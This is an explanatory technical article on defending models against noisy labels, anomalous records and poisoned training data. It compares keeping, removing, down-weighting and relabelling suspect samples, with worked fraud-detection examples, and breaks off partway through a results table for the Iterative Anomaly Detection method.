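# Down-weighting or relabelling suspect training data: sample weights and pseudo-labels as defences against noise and poisoning

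## Contaminated training data and what can be done with a suspect sample

Most methods for training machine-learning models assume that the training data is sound, for example that each photograph has the right label or that a table of normal records holds only normal records. A training set is contaminated when an unknown part of its samples is anomalous, mislabelled or planted. The contamination ratio is the size of that part as a fraction of the whole. Once a training method has flagged a sample as suspect, it can lower the sample's weight, a number usually between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution to training, or give the sample a pseudo-label, which is a label assigned by a model. In *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023) prefer to lower the weight because, they argue, a wrong pseudo-label can itself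 do damage.

Card fraud shows how training data becomes contaminated. A widely used public dataset, described in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), holds 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) are marked as fraudulent. In the data behind *Transformer-Based Financial Fraud Detection with Cloud-Optimized Real-Time Streaming* (2025), such marks came from customers' reports and from experts who confirmed cases by hand. A fraud that the cardholder never noticed may have neither, and it then stays in the data as an ordinary payment. If a bank trains a model of ordinary spending on all the unmarked payments, it trains on these missed frauds too. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) give the same example in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, along with medical image collections that contain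 undetected cancers.

### Why a few bad samples can move the result

Training means adjusting a model's parameters so as to lower an average. Each sample $x_i$ has a loss $l(x_i)$, which is large when the model handles the sample badly, and the quantity to be lowered is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(x_i).$$

Every sample has the same weight, $1/n$, in the average loss, but some can affect the fitted model far more than others. In the simplest model, a single number represents a typical payment and the loss is the squared distance from that number, so the mean minimises the average loss. If 99 payments average €50, adding one of €5,050 doubles the mean to €100. More generally, *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026) shows that moving a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points by a vector $v$ shifts the mean by $\epsilon\lVert v\rVert$, so even a small fraction can shift it a long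 way if those points are moved far enough.

Bad samples damage a neural network differently from how they damage a mean. The network is flexible enough to fit them along with the good samples, and once it does, they no longer look unusual. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose training pushes the anomaly score towards zero at every training point, including contaminants, so anomalies in the training set end up with low scores.

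### Learning what is normal

The bank's problem is one of anomaly detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Formally, it lies where the probability density of normal data is below a threshold. Labelled anomalies are scarce and too varied to list, so detectors usually learn a model of normal data and give each new sample an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from that model. The review sorts detectors into three main groups, and Kim and colleagues add their weights to one detector from each group, which they call the base model.

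An autoencoder consists of an encoder network that compresses a sample into a few numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the sample from them. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal samples well and others badly. The squared reconstruction error is both the training loss and the anomaly score.

Deep SVDD (support vector data description) learns to map samples to points close to a centre in a feature space. The squared distance from the centre is again both the training loss and the anomaly score.

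A normalising flow is a chain of invertible transformations that turns a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into the distribution of the data. Because the steps are invertible, the flow can compute the exact likelihood of any sample. Training maximises the likelihood of the training set, and a sample with a low likelihood gets a high anomaly score.

Anomaly detectors are usually compared by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Kim and colleagues measured it on the Satellite benchmark, in which 31.6% of 6,435 samples are outliers, and again after cutting the outliers to 0.1%. AUC was lower at the higher contamination, falling from 82.1% to 62.0% for the plain autoencoder, from 85.9% to 68.2% for Deep SVDD, and from 95.3% to 72.3% for the flow. The low-contamination figures are based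 on a handful of anomalies and vary a lot between runs (by 15 points for the autoencoder), but all three models did worse with more contamination.

A third of the data is a high contamination rate, however. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) reports a median anomaly share of 5% across 57 benchmark datasets, and contamination at such rates can do only slight harm. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) added increasing amounts of known anomalies to clean reference data and compared a detector with and without cleaning. Cleaning gained 0.1 points at 2% contamination, 0.5 at 5%, 1.5 at 10% and 2.0 at 20%. With eight datasets, even the 2.0-point gain was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

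The contamination ratio alone does not determine how much harm contamination does. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, Donné, Davis and colleagues raised the contamination in monitoring data from a set of server machines. An autoencoder's performance barely changed on some machines and fell quickly on others, which tended to be those whose anomalies were scattered rather than clustered. The correlation is modest (0.40), and their measure ignores how close the anomalies are to the normal data, but the result is still a reason to distrust any rule that contamination below a fixed level, such as 5%, can be ignored.

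### Kinds of contamination

The unnoticed fraud is an anomalous input, meaning that the record itself does not belong among normal ones. In industrial monitoring, Donné and colleagues trace such records to patchy maintenance logs, undetected faults, and sensor or communication failures.

A wrong label on an ordinary input is a different defect from an anomalous input. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) uses "noisy" only for samples with a wrong label and an intact input. A clear photograph of a truck labelled "automobile" would count. The causes listed in the survey include poor images, experts' mistakes, disagreement between experts and accidental clicks. Such a sample is worth keeping if someone can correct the label. A sample can also have both defects. If a set of handwritten digits contains a photograph of an animal labelled "7", the input is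 anomalous and the label is wrong, and no other digit would be correct.

In poisoning, somebody plants samples in the training data to make the model go wrong. These samples may look like either of the other kinds, or may not look suspicious at all. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) mentions an adversary who slips stealthy samples into the training data of a fraud or intrusion detector to distort its boundary between normal and abnormal.

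What determines which samples are bad matters just as much. In the mildest case, it is chance. Experimenters often flip labels symmetrically, with the same probability for every wrong class, or asymmetrically, between similar classes such as truck and automobile. In both cases the risk depends only on the class. With input-dependent noise, the risk varies from sample to sample. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical diagnosis from images as the standard example, since a blurred or borderline scan is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. For two classes, it requires the two error rates at any given input to add up to less than 1, because otherwise the label there is no longer evidence for the true class. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) calls input-dependent noise the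 more realistic model of annotators' errors. It is also harder to defend against, because the errors are concentrated among difficult samples, which a model handles badly even when their labels are right.

Bahng and Zhang describe three adversaries, which differ in how much they can see. The weakest picks a distribution of bad data in advance, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training set comes from it. A stronger one looks at each sample separately and decides whether to corrupt it. The strongest sees the whole set, knows which algorithm will run on it, and then replaces any fraction $\epsilon$ of the samples with whatever it likes, so it can coordinate the planted points. In high dimensions, honest samples already lie far from their mean, so this adversary can place its points no farther out than the honest ones but shift them all in one direction. Each point passes a distance test, yet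 together they move the mean. Filters with provable guarantees search for the shared direction instead. No algorithm can recover the mean of an arbitrary distribution if the adversary controls half the data.

### Wrong labels and the early loss

In classification with noisy labels, defences usually identify bad samples by when the network learns them, because they can't rely on distance from normality. Networks tend to learn the patterns that most labels agree on before they memorise the exceptions. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked this in a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones. After five epochs (passes over the training set), the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled samples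 when 20% of all labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and the network had memorised half of the wrong labels by epochs 18 to 23. Test accuracy peaked before then, and by epoch 200 it had fallen from 97.3% to 85.5% with 20% wrong labels and from 96.5% to 65.9% with 40%.

A sample's loss early in training can help indicate whether its label is correct. Suppose that at this stage the network gives a handwritten 3 a 95% probability of being a 3 and a 1% probability of being an 8. Under the standard cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, the loss is 0.05 if the sample is labelled "3" and 4.6 if it is labelled "8". The small-loss hypothesis, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces to work by Arpit and colleagues, is that samples whose loss stays small are probably labelled correctly. Many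 methods for handling noisy labels start from this hypothesis.

This approach has known weaknesses. Cordeiro and Carneiro point out that hard samples with correct labels can behave like mislabelled ones, and that some mislabelled samples look clean. Systematic errors are worse than random ones. When Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40% of the samples of each digit as the next digit up, the network was already predicting the next digit for part of each class after one epoch, and its prediction matched the wrong label on about a fifth of the mislabelled samples.

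The order of learning can even reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on modular addition (adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) and found that the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. They saw a similar order on MNIST. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives mathematically that, for modular addition, the loss on uniformly random labels falls faster at the start. Liu and Lu used the entire training set for every update, so each epoch was a single update. Baygorrea and Gomes trained in small batches, with many updates per epoch, so the two results may describe different moments in training. Either way, a method that relies on early learning has to judge samples after the first few updates but before the network starts memorising.

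### Keep, remove, down-weight or relabel

In the bank example, a detector flags a €900 payment for electronics, made abroad at three in the morning. It may be an unreported fraud or a traveller's purchase to replace a broken laptop. Suppose the detector is Deep SVDD and the payment's squared distance from the centre is 9.

| Response | What the payment adds to the sum of losses | If it is fraud | If it is honest |
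|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9 | Training pulls fraud towards the centre | The model learns a rare but normal purchase |
| Remove | 0 | No harm done | The model loses the example |
| Down-weight to 0.2 | 1.8 | A fifth of the harmful pull remains | A fifth of the useful pull remains |
| Relabel as an anomaly | 1/9 | Training pushes fraud away from the centre | Training pushes honest purchases of this sort away |

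Qiu and colleagues call the first response "Blind" training, in which the bank hopes that contamination is low and that the clean majority outweighs it. They call removal "Refine", while Masakuna and colleagues call it "hard cleaning" and accept that it may discard a few rare but useful samples. Removal is the extreme case of down-weighting, and *RoCA* (2025) describes it as retraining with the suspects' weights set to 0.

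Relabelling requires a second loss for anomalies, which a plain detector lacks. For Deep SVDD, Qiu and colleagues use one divided by the squared distance, hence the 1/9 in the table, so lowering this loss moves the sample farther from the centre. A correctly identified fraud then shows the model where normal payments do not lie, information that neither removal nor a low weight can provide. In their experiments, relabelling did better than both blind training and removal. Ordinary classification needs no second loss because the classes already exist, so the digit's label changes from "8" to "3" and training continues as before.

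As the last column shows, if the traveller is honest, a low weight gives the detector slightly less information about travellers, whereas a new label turns the payment into false evidence against them. However, Cordeiro and Carneiro note that the right weights are hard to set without a separate set of clean samples.

### The argument for weights

Kim and colleagues weight each sample by its estimated normality, which they derive from the detector's own anomaly score, and repeatedly retrain the detector. Their one-sentence justification for using weights instead of pseudo-labels is that misclassified pseudo-labels "may act as another source of outliers". Their experiments do not test this claim directly, because they compare whole methods rather than swapping labels for weights with everything else fixed. They also do not include an adversary. Extending the argument to a general case for weights,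 including as a defence against poisoning, requires four premises, each of which could fail.

1. Scores can separate good samples from bad. If rare honest samples score like anomalies, or memorised anomalies score like normal data, the weights fall in the wrong places.
2. A wrong pseudo-label does more harm than a wrong weight. This has to hold after counting what correct pseudo-labels add, and for the number of mistakes that each method really makes.
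3. Weights change the final model. A network flexible enough to fit every sample might reach the same end point whatever the weights were.
4. The adversary cannot choose samples that earn high weights. Someone who knows how the scores arise can try to plant samples that look entirely normal to the detector, and a weighting method would then leave them at full strength.

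## What a weight does to training and how it differs from a new label

Whether a wrong pseudo-label does more harm than a wrong weight depends on what each of them does to a training step. A sample weight $w_i$ multiplies the loss of sample $x_i$, so the average loss and its gradient become

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, l(x_i), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla l(x_i).$$

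The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to the model's parameters, and a training step moves the parameters a short way against it. A sample's weight is constant during the step, so it scales the sample's gradient without changing its direction. A weight of 2 has the same effect as a second copy of the sample, and a weight of 0 removes it. Networks with batch normalisation are a small exception, because they rescale their internal values by averages over each batch, and a sample with zero weight still enters those averages if it stays in the batch. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes only the size of the step, so its direction depends only on the weights' relative sizes.

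If we knew exactly which samples were contaminated, the natural choice would be to give them weight 0 and the rest equal weights. In *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024) try to approach these weights by alternating between two steps. They train the model with the weights fixed, then fix the model and choose the weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty for departing from equal weights. The solution gives weight 0 to every sample whose loss exceeds the lowest loss by more than a threshold, and moves the freed weight to the samples with the lowest loss. This amounts to removing the high-loss samples, except that a sample can regain its weight if its loss later falls.

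### Two kinds of importance weight

The term "importance weight" covers two quantities. One is a trust score between 0 and 1 for how likely a sample is to be clean, such as Kim and colleagues' normality weights. Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020) show in *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* that the best trust weights are proportional to the probability that each sample is clean, provided that the bad samples add the same expected loss whatever the model predicts. This condition holds only roughly for cross-entropy, because the expected loss on random labels is higher for confident predictions than for cautious ones.

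The other quantity is a density ratio, which Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, use to correct for wrong labels:

$$\beta(x,y) = \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{noisy}}(x,y)}.$$

Averaging the weighted loss over the noisy data gives the average loss on clean data, because the noisy probability cancels:

$$\sum_{x,y} P_{\text{noisy}}(x,y)\,\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{noisy}}(x,y)}\,l(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{clean}}(x,y)\,l(x,y).$$

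A density ratio is never negative, but it can exceed 1. Suppose a bank never marks an honest payment as fraud but misses 40% of frauds. Out of 100 payments of a kind that is fraudulent half the time, it records 30 as fraud and 70 as honest, and 20 of those 70 are really frauds. The trust score is 1 for a payment marked as fraud and 50/70, or 0.71, for one recorded as honest. The density ratios are 50/30, or 1.67, and 0.71. Weighted by density ratio, the 30 marked payments count as 50 and so do the other 70, which restores the true balance. Weighted by trust, they count as 30 and 50, and a model would learn that only 37.5% of such payments are fraudulent. The trust scores discount the false records but don't make up for the frauds missing from the fraud class.

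In general, the density ratio is the trust score divided by the fraction of the true class that keeps its correct label. If both classes lose the same fraction of their correct labels, the two kinds of weight are proportional and lead to the same model. If one class loses a larger fraction, trust weights leave it under-represented, even when every trust score is exactly right.

The density ratio has a price, which is that someone has to know or estimate how often each class loses its label. Liu and Tao write $\rho_{+1}$ and $\rho_{-1}$ for the rates at which the two classes flip, and show that

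$$\beta(x,y) = \frac{P_{\text{noisy}}(y\mid x) - \rho_{-y}}{(1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1})\,P_{\text{noisy}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\rho_{-y}$ is the rate at which the other class receives the label $y$. They estimate a flip rate from inputs whose true class is certain. Among payments that are all frauds, for instance, the fraction recorded as honest is the flip rate for fraud. This requires that such inputs exist and that the rate depends only on the class, which rules out input-dependent noise. The formula also becomes unstable under heavy noise. When both rates are 45%, the factor $1/(1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1})$ is 10, and it magnifies any error in the estimates tenfold.

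### Robust losses as implicit weights

Some training methods weight samples without computing an explicit score for each. The oldest belong to robust regression, which statisticians developed mainly between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s. Let $r$ be the residual, the difference between an observed value and the model's prediction. Under the squared loss $r^2/2$, a sample pulls on the fit in proportion to its residual, so a distant outlier pulls very hard. Huber's loss is the same up to a threshold $k$ and then grows only in a straight line:

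$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & |r|\le k \\ k|r|-\tfrac{1}{2}k^2 & |r|>k. \end{cases}$$

Its slope is $r$ inside the threshold and $\pm k$ outside. Dividing that slope by $r$, the slope of the squared loss, gives the weight that would turn one into the other:

$$w = \min\left(1, \frac{k}{|r|}\right).$$

The weights depend on the residuals, the residuals depend on the fit, and the fit depends on the weights. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, describe the usual solution, iteratively reweighted least squares. It starts from an ordinary fit, computes residuals and weights, refits with those weights, and repeats until the estimates settle.

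The 99 payments of €50 and the one of €5,050 have a mean of €100. With $k$ set to €10, the first weights are 0.2 for the ordinary payments, whose residuals from that mean are €50 in size, and 0.002 for the outlier, whose residual is €4,950. The weighted mean is then €50.51. The ordinary payments are now well within the threshold and get full weight, so the next estimate is €50.10, where the procedure settles. *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (2020) points out that the procedure is an instance of majorisation-minimisation. Each weighted least-squares objective equals a scaled Huber loss at the current residuals and lies above it everywhere else, so minimising the objective cannot raise the Huber loss.

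The outlier keeps some influence however far away it is, because its weight times its residual is always €10. The bisquare loss, which Fox and Weisberg also describe, instead lowers the weight to 0 beyond its threshold. They compare these methods by predicting the prestige of 45 occupations from income and education. Ministers and railroad conductors fit the pattern badly. The coefficient on income is 0.60 with ordinary least squares, 0.70 with Huber weights, 0.78 with bisquare weights and 0.87 after removing those two occupations.

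Changing the data can give the same estimate. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, give every observation its own correction, fit the corrected values by ordinary least squares, and add a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. The best correction is zero for small residuals and otherwise moves the value to within $k$ of the fit. The resulting fit is exactly Huber's. In the payments example, this changes €5,050 to €60.10 and leaves the other payments unchanged, so the plain mean of the corrected payments is €50.10. Giving €5,050 a weight of 0.002 produces the same estimate as replacing it with €60.10 at full weight. If the correction moves a value all the way to the fit, its residual becomes zero, which amounts to removing the observation.

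Huber weights protect poorly against outliers whose inputs are also unusual, because such points pull the fit towards them and their residuals stay small. She and Owen tried the Huber-type penalty on a standard artificial dataset of 75 points, ten of them outliers. It flagged four good points and missed all ten outliers, and tuning the threshold did not help. A version that moves suspect labels all the way to the fitted values flagged exactly the ten outliers.

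### One suspect label, four responses

For a classifier, the difference between the predicted probability and the label serves as the residual. A two-class network produces a number $z$, called a logit, and converts it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for class 1. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is $p - y$, where $y$ is the label, 0 or 1. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, emphasise that a label affects the gradient only through this difference. The input and the network determine the rest of the gradient, so one number is enough to compare the possible responses to a suspect label.

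Some classification losses tolerate noise because they implicitly weight the examples. With the mean absolute error between label and prediction, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a constant and by the probability that the model assigns to the observed label. Labels to which the model assigns a low probability therefore get low weights. Hard samples with correct labels also get low weights, which fits the report by Cordeiro and Carneiro that this loss resists noise but tends to underfit.

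Suppose the bank trains a classifier and codes honest payments as 1 and frauds as 0. One payment has the label 1, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.4. If the bank keeps the label, the slope is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$, and training raises the logit, making "honest" more probable. A weight of 0.2 shrinks the slope to -0.12. If the bank relabels the payment as fraud, the slope is $0.4 - 0 = +0.4$, and training lowers the logit. The error of each response is the distance between its slope and the slope that the true label would give.

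| Response | Slope on the logit | Error if it is fraud (suspicion right) | Error if it is honest (suspicion wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | -0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Weight 0.2 | -0.12 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Remove | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Relabel as fraud | +0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

A mistaken relabelling does more harm than a mistaken removal, with an error of 1.0 compared with 0.6. But a correct relabelling is better than a correct removal by the same amount, 0.4. The case for caution therefore depends on large errors doing disproportionately more harm than small ones, or on relabelling being wrong too often.

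### How sure a new label has to be

Squaring the errors is the usual way to make large ones count for more. Let $q$ be the probability that the new label is right. Removal then has an expected squared error of $qp^2 + (1-q)(1-p)^2$. Relabelling has an expected squared error of $1-q$, since its error is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. Relabelling is better when

$$1-q < qp^2 + (1-q)(1-p)^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 1-\frac{p}{2}.$$

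With $p = 0.4$, the new label has to be right more than 80% of the time. By a similar calculation, keeping the old label beats removal when $q$ is below $(1-p)/2$, which is 30% here. Between 30% and 80%, removal is the best of the three.

The threshold rises as the model's probability for the old label falls, from 80% at $p = 0.4$ to 97.5% at $p = 0.05$. This is because a model that already gives "fraud" a probability of 95% gains little from a correct fraud label, while a mistaken one still has an error of 1.

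On this measure, a model's current probability can therefore never justify relabelling an example instead of removing it. If the model is well calibrated and $q$ is simply its probability for the new class, then $q = 1-p$, which is always below $1-p/2$. The extra confidence must come from another source, such as a second model, an average over earlier epochs or a person who checks the record.

Averaging over many similar samples does not change the threshold. The expected squared error is a systematic part plus $q(1-q)$, which is the same for all the responses, so the response with the smaller squared error also has the smaller systematic error. Using absolute error instead of squared error does change the threshold, and relabelling is then better whenever $q$ exceeds 50%.

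A soft label has a lower expected squared error than any of the hard choices. The best target is the probability that the old label is correct, $1-q$. At $q = 0.8$, the target is 0.2 and the expected squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for both removal and relabelling.

### When a soft label is the same as a weight

Some soft labels are only weights in another form. Suppose a training method mixes the observed label with the model's current prediction, giving a share $a$ to the label:

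$$t = ay + (1-a)p.$$

If the method then treats $t$ as a fixed target, the slope is

$$p - t = p - ay - (1-a)p = a(p-y),$$

which is exactly the slope at a sample weight of $a$. The same algebra works for any number of classes. The model's own prediction contributes nothing, because training a model towards what it already predicts doesn't move it.

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, introduced such mixed targets as soft bootstrapping. They gave the model's prediction a 5% share of the target for every sample. With fixed targets, that would multiply every gradient by 0.95, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller step size. As they note, letting the gradient also pass through the prediction inside the target is equivalent to adding a term that rewards confident predictions, whatever the label. For the suspect payment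 with $a = 0.2$, this extra term would change the slope from -0.12 to about -0.04.

Mixing the given label with the model's prediction can still be useful if the prediction's share varies between samples. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) uses each sample's loss to estimate the probability that its label is wrong, and uses that probability as the prediction's share. The soft version with fixed targets is then identical to weighting each sample by a trust score. The paper found that variable shares worked better than constant ones, as one would expect if a constant share mostly rescales the step.

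Weighting and relabelling have different effects once the method sharpens the prediction into a definite class. In the example the model favours fraud, so the sharpened prediction is 0 and the target is $t = a$. With $a = 0.2$, the slope is $0.4 - 0.2 = +0.2$, whereas a weight of 0.2 gives -0.12, so the same trust score now pushes the model in the opposite direction. *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (2021) includes a variant that uses each sample's weight as the old label's share of the target and gives the rest to the predicted class. Reed and colleagues also tried sharpened targets, and warned that a model that discounts its labels too heavily may settle on wrong predictions.

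They also part when the target comes from another model. This is the standard arrangement in knowledge distillation, where a "student" network trains on the output probabilities of a "teacher". With two classes, a target $t$ for the observed label has the same effect as a weight of

$$w = \frac{t-p}{1-p}.$$

Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, derive a general version of this factor and point out that with two classes, distillation mainly rescales gradients. If the student gives the observed label a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the weight is 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the weight is -0.5, and training pushes the student away from the label. Full relabelling sets $t = 0$, which gives a weight of -0.67. A weight between 0 and 1 can only reproduce targets of $p$ or higher, so it can remove a label's influence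 but cannot push the student away from that label.

New labels can also come from the model's own earlier predictions. Chiu and colleagues build on self-adaptive training, which keeps a soft label for every sample and gradually moves it towards the model's predictions. Suppose a sample is wrongly labelled "honest", and its stored soft label gives "honest" a probability of 0.1. If the network later starts to memorise the wrong label and raises its own probability to 0.4, the slope is 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, so training pushes the probability back down. Lowering the sample's weight could at most have stopped the wrong label from pushing it up.

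Self-adaptive training also weights each sample by the largest probability in its soft label. This makes sense when the label changes with the model's prediction, but would be a poor choice for a fixed label. If a sample is labelled "honest" and the model gives "honest" 5% and "fraud" 95%, the sample would get a weight of 0.95 even though the model gives its label a probability of only 5%. Tang and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier conjecture in *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018), and argue that the weight should follow the teacher's confidence in the correct class.

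With three or more classes, a sample weight, even a negative one, cannot reproduce the effect of every soft label, because a single number cannot indicate which of the other classes is plausible. Furlanello and colleagues split the gradient from a teacher into a part for the correct class, which resembles a sample weight, and a part for all the other classes. Suppose an image is labelled "8", and the student assigns probabilities of 0.4 to "8", 0.5 to "3" and 0.1 to "0". Training on that label with any positive weight pushes the score for "3" down five times as hard as the score for "0". A teacher that assigns 0.5 to "8", 0.5 to "3" and 0 to "0" leaves the score for "3" unchanged and lowers only the score for "0".

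A theorem by Chen and colleagues may seem to contradict this, but it is about how low the average loss can go and does not guarantee the model that correct labels would have produced. In their setting, a trainer may eliminate, correct or replace a limited number of samples to make the average loss as low as possible. They prove that changing weights alone comes close to the lowest achievable loss, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. A sample with zero weight already contributes zero loss, so correcting its label cannot lower the loss further.

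### How far the premise holds for a single sample

On a clean sample, a wrong new label is worse than a wrong removal for any $p$, since the errors are 1 and $1-p$ respectively. Experimental evidence also suggests that mistaken removals do little harm. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) removed the examples a detector had flagged and retrained the model. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by between -1.7 and +1.8 points. Random removal is a mild test, though, because it spreads the loss evenly, whereas a detector's mistakes tend to fall on rare or difficult samples.

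A wrong weight on a contaminated sample loses information and also trains the model in the wrong direction. If the payment is fraud, a weight of 0.2 still leaves a slope of -0.12 in that direction. This remaining slope matters more as training goes on. Liu and colleagues prove for a simple linear classifier that the gradients of correctly labelled samples shrink as the model learns them, while those of mislabelled samples grow until they dominate. In the earlier digits example, a 3 with the right label and a predicted probability of 95% has a slope of -0.05 on the logit of its label. The same digit labelled "8", with a predicted probability of 1% for that label, has a slope of -0.99, as large as those of about 20 correctly labelled digits combined. At a weight of 0.2 it still matches four of them, which is one reason weights can lose their effect in long training.

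Whether new labels are accurate enough for relabelling to beat removal varies widely. In one noise setting of *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), 95% of the method's label changes were correct. By the two-class rule, that is accurate enough wherever the model gives the old label a probability above about 9%. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), only 58% to 60% of the examples flagged just after warm-up were mislabelled. At most that share of their new labels could be right, so relabelling should do worse than removal unless the model gives the old label a probability above 80%. The paper's own comparison of relabelling and removal was inconclusive. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that every detected error receives its true label, though it acknowledges that relabelling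 in practice can introduce new errors.

Compared with removing a sample, giving it a correct new label adds a slope of size $p$ in the right direction. This slope is small while the model gives the old label a low probability, and it approaches 1 once the model has memorised that label. Removing the sample at that point only stops reinforcing the mistake and leaves other samples to undo it. But a model that has memorised a wrong label now predicts that label, so the correction has to come from earlier predictions or from outside the model.

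In anomaly detection, the setting of Kim and colleagues' argument, the balance also depends on the loss for anomalies. With Deep SVDD and the inverse loss of Qiu and colleagues, the loss for a sample at distance $d$ from the centre has a slope of $2d$ if the sample is labelled normal and $-2/d^3$ if it is labelled an anomaly. The €900 payment had a squared distance of 9, so $d = 3$. Its slope is 6 if the bank keeps it, 1.2 at a weight of 0.2, 0 if the bank removes it and about -0.07 if the bank relabels it. Relabelling a sample that far out has nearly the same effect as removing it, whether the suspicion is right or wrong. At a distance of 0.5 the slopes are 1 and -16, so a wrong anomaly label on an ordinary payment would push it outwards sixteen times as hard as its correct label pulls it in.

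## Turning an estimate of normality into a weight

An anomaly score has no fixed scale. A reconstruction error of 3 may be ordinary in one dataset and extreme in another, so a method that weights samples by their normality needs a rule for converting scores into weights. Kim and colleagues take the scale from the scores themselves. Their method, Iterative Anomaly Detection (IAD), works with any base model that gives each sample a loss and an anomaly score:

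1. Set every weight to 1 and train the base model as usual.
2. Compute the anomaly score $s_i$ of every training sample.
3. Give each sample the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(s_i-\beta)}}, \qquad \beta = s_{\text{med}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\tau\,\min(s_{\text{med}}-s_{\min},\; s_{\max}-s_{\text{med}})},$$

   where $s_{\text{med}}$, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the median, lowest and highest scores.

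4. Train with these weights and go back to step 2, for up to 15 rounds on tabular data or 10 on images.
5. Keep the model from the round in which the fewest samples crossed the median rank, compared with the round before.

The weight follows a sigmoid curve that falls from 1 for low scores to 0 for high ones. It equals one half when the score is $\beta$, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls. Kim and colleagues set $1/\tau$ to 4.

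Suppose five samples have scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The median is 3, the lowest score lies 2 below it and the highest lies 17 above it. The smaller gap gives $\alpha = 4/2 = 2$, and the weights are 0.98, 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 and almost 0. Using the smaller gap stops a single extreme score from flattening the curve. With the larger gap, $\alpha$ would be 4/17, and the first four weights would lie between 0.44 and 0.62.

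### A cut at the median

The sample with a score of 4 looks much more like its neighbours than like the outlier at 20, yet it loses 88% of its weight because the curve is centred on the median. The median sample always gets a weight of 0.5, and every sample with a higher score gets less. Almost half of the good samples therefore fall below half weight, even if only 1% of the training set is contaminated or none of it is.

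Many of those good samples can get weights far below half. If the score is a squared distance from a centre, and the clean points form a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud around it, the scores follow an exponential distribution. The lowest score is then close to 0, and a quarter of the samples score more than twice the median. IAD gives each sample in that quarter a weight below 0.02.

In exchange, IAD doesn't need an estimate of how contaminated the data is, and it has few settings to tune. Kim and colleagues tried values of $1/\tau$ from 4 to 25, and the results barely changed in most cases, though Deep SVDD's fluctuated in some. At $1/\tau = 25$, the weights in the example would be 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 to five decimal places, which is close to removing the upper half of the data. So on these benchmarks, the effect seems to depend mostly on where the cutoff falls and little on the curve's gentle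 slope.

### Gains over the base models

Kim and colleagues ran each method ten times on five tabular datasets. The table gives the average AUC in per cent, first for the base model and then for IAD.

| Dataset (contamination) | Deep SVDD | Normalising flow | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (31.6%) | 68.2 → 80.7 | 72.3 → 74.3 | 62.0 → 70.2 |
| Arrhythmia (14.6%) | 74.7 → 80.0 | 84.4 → 85.9 | 74.0 → 75.6 |
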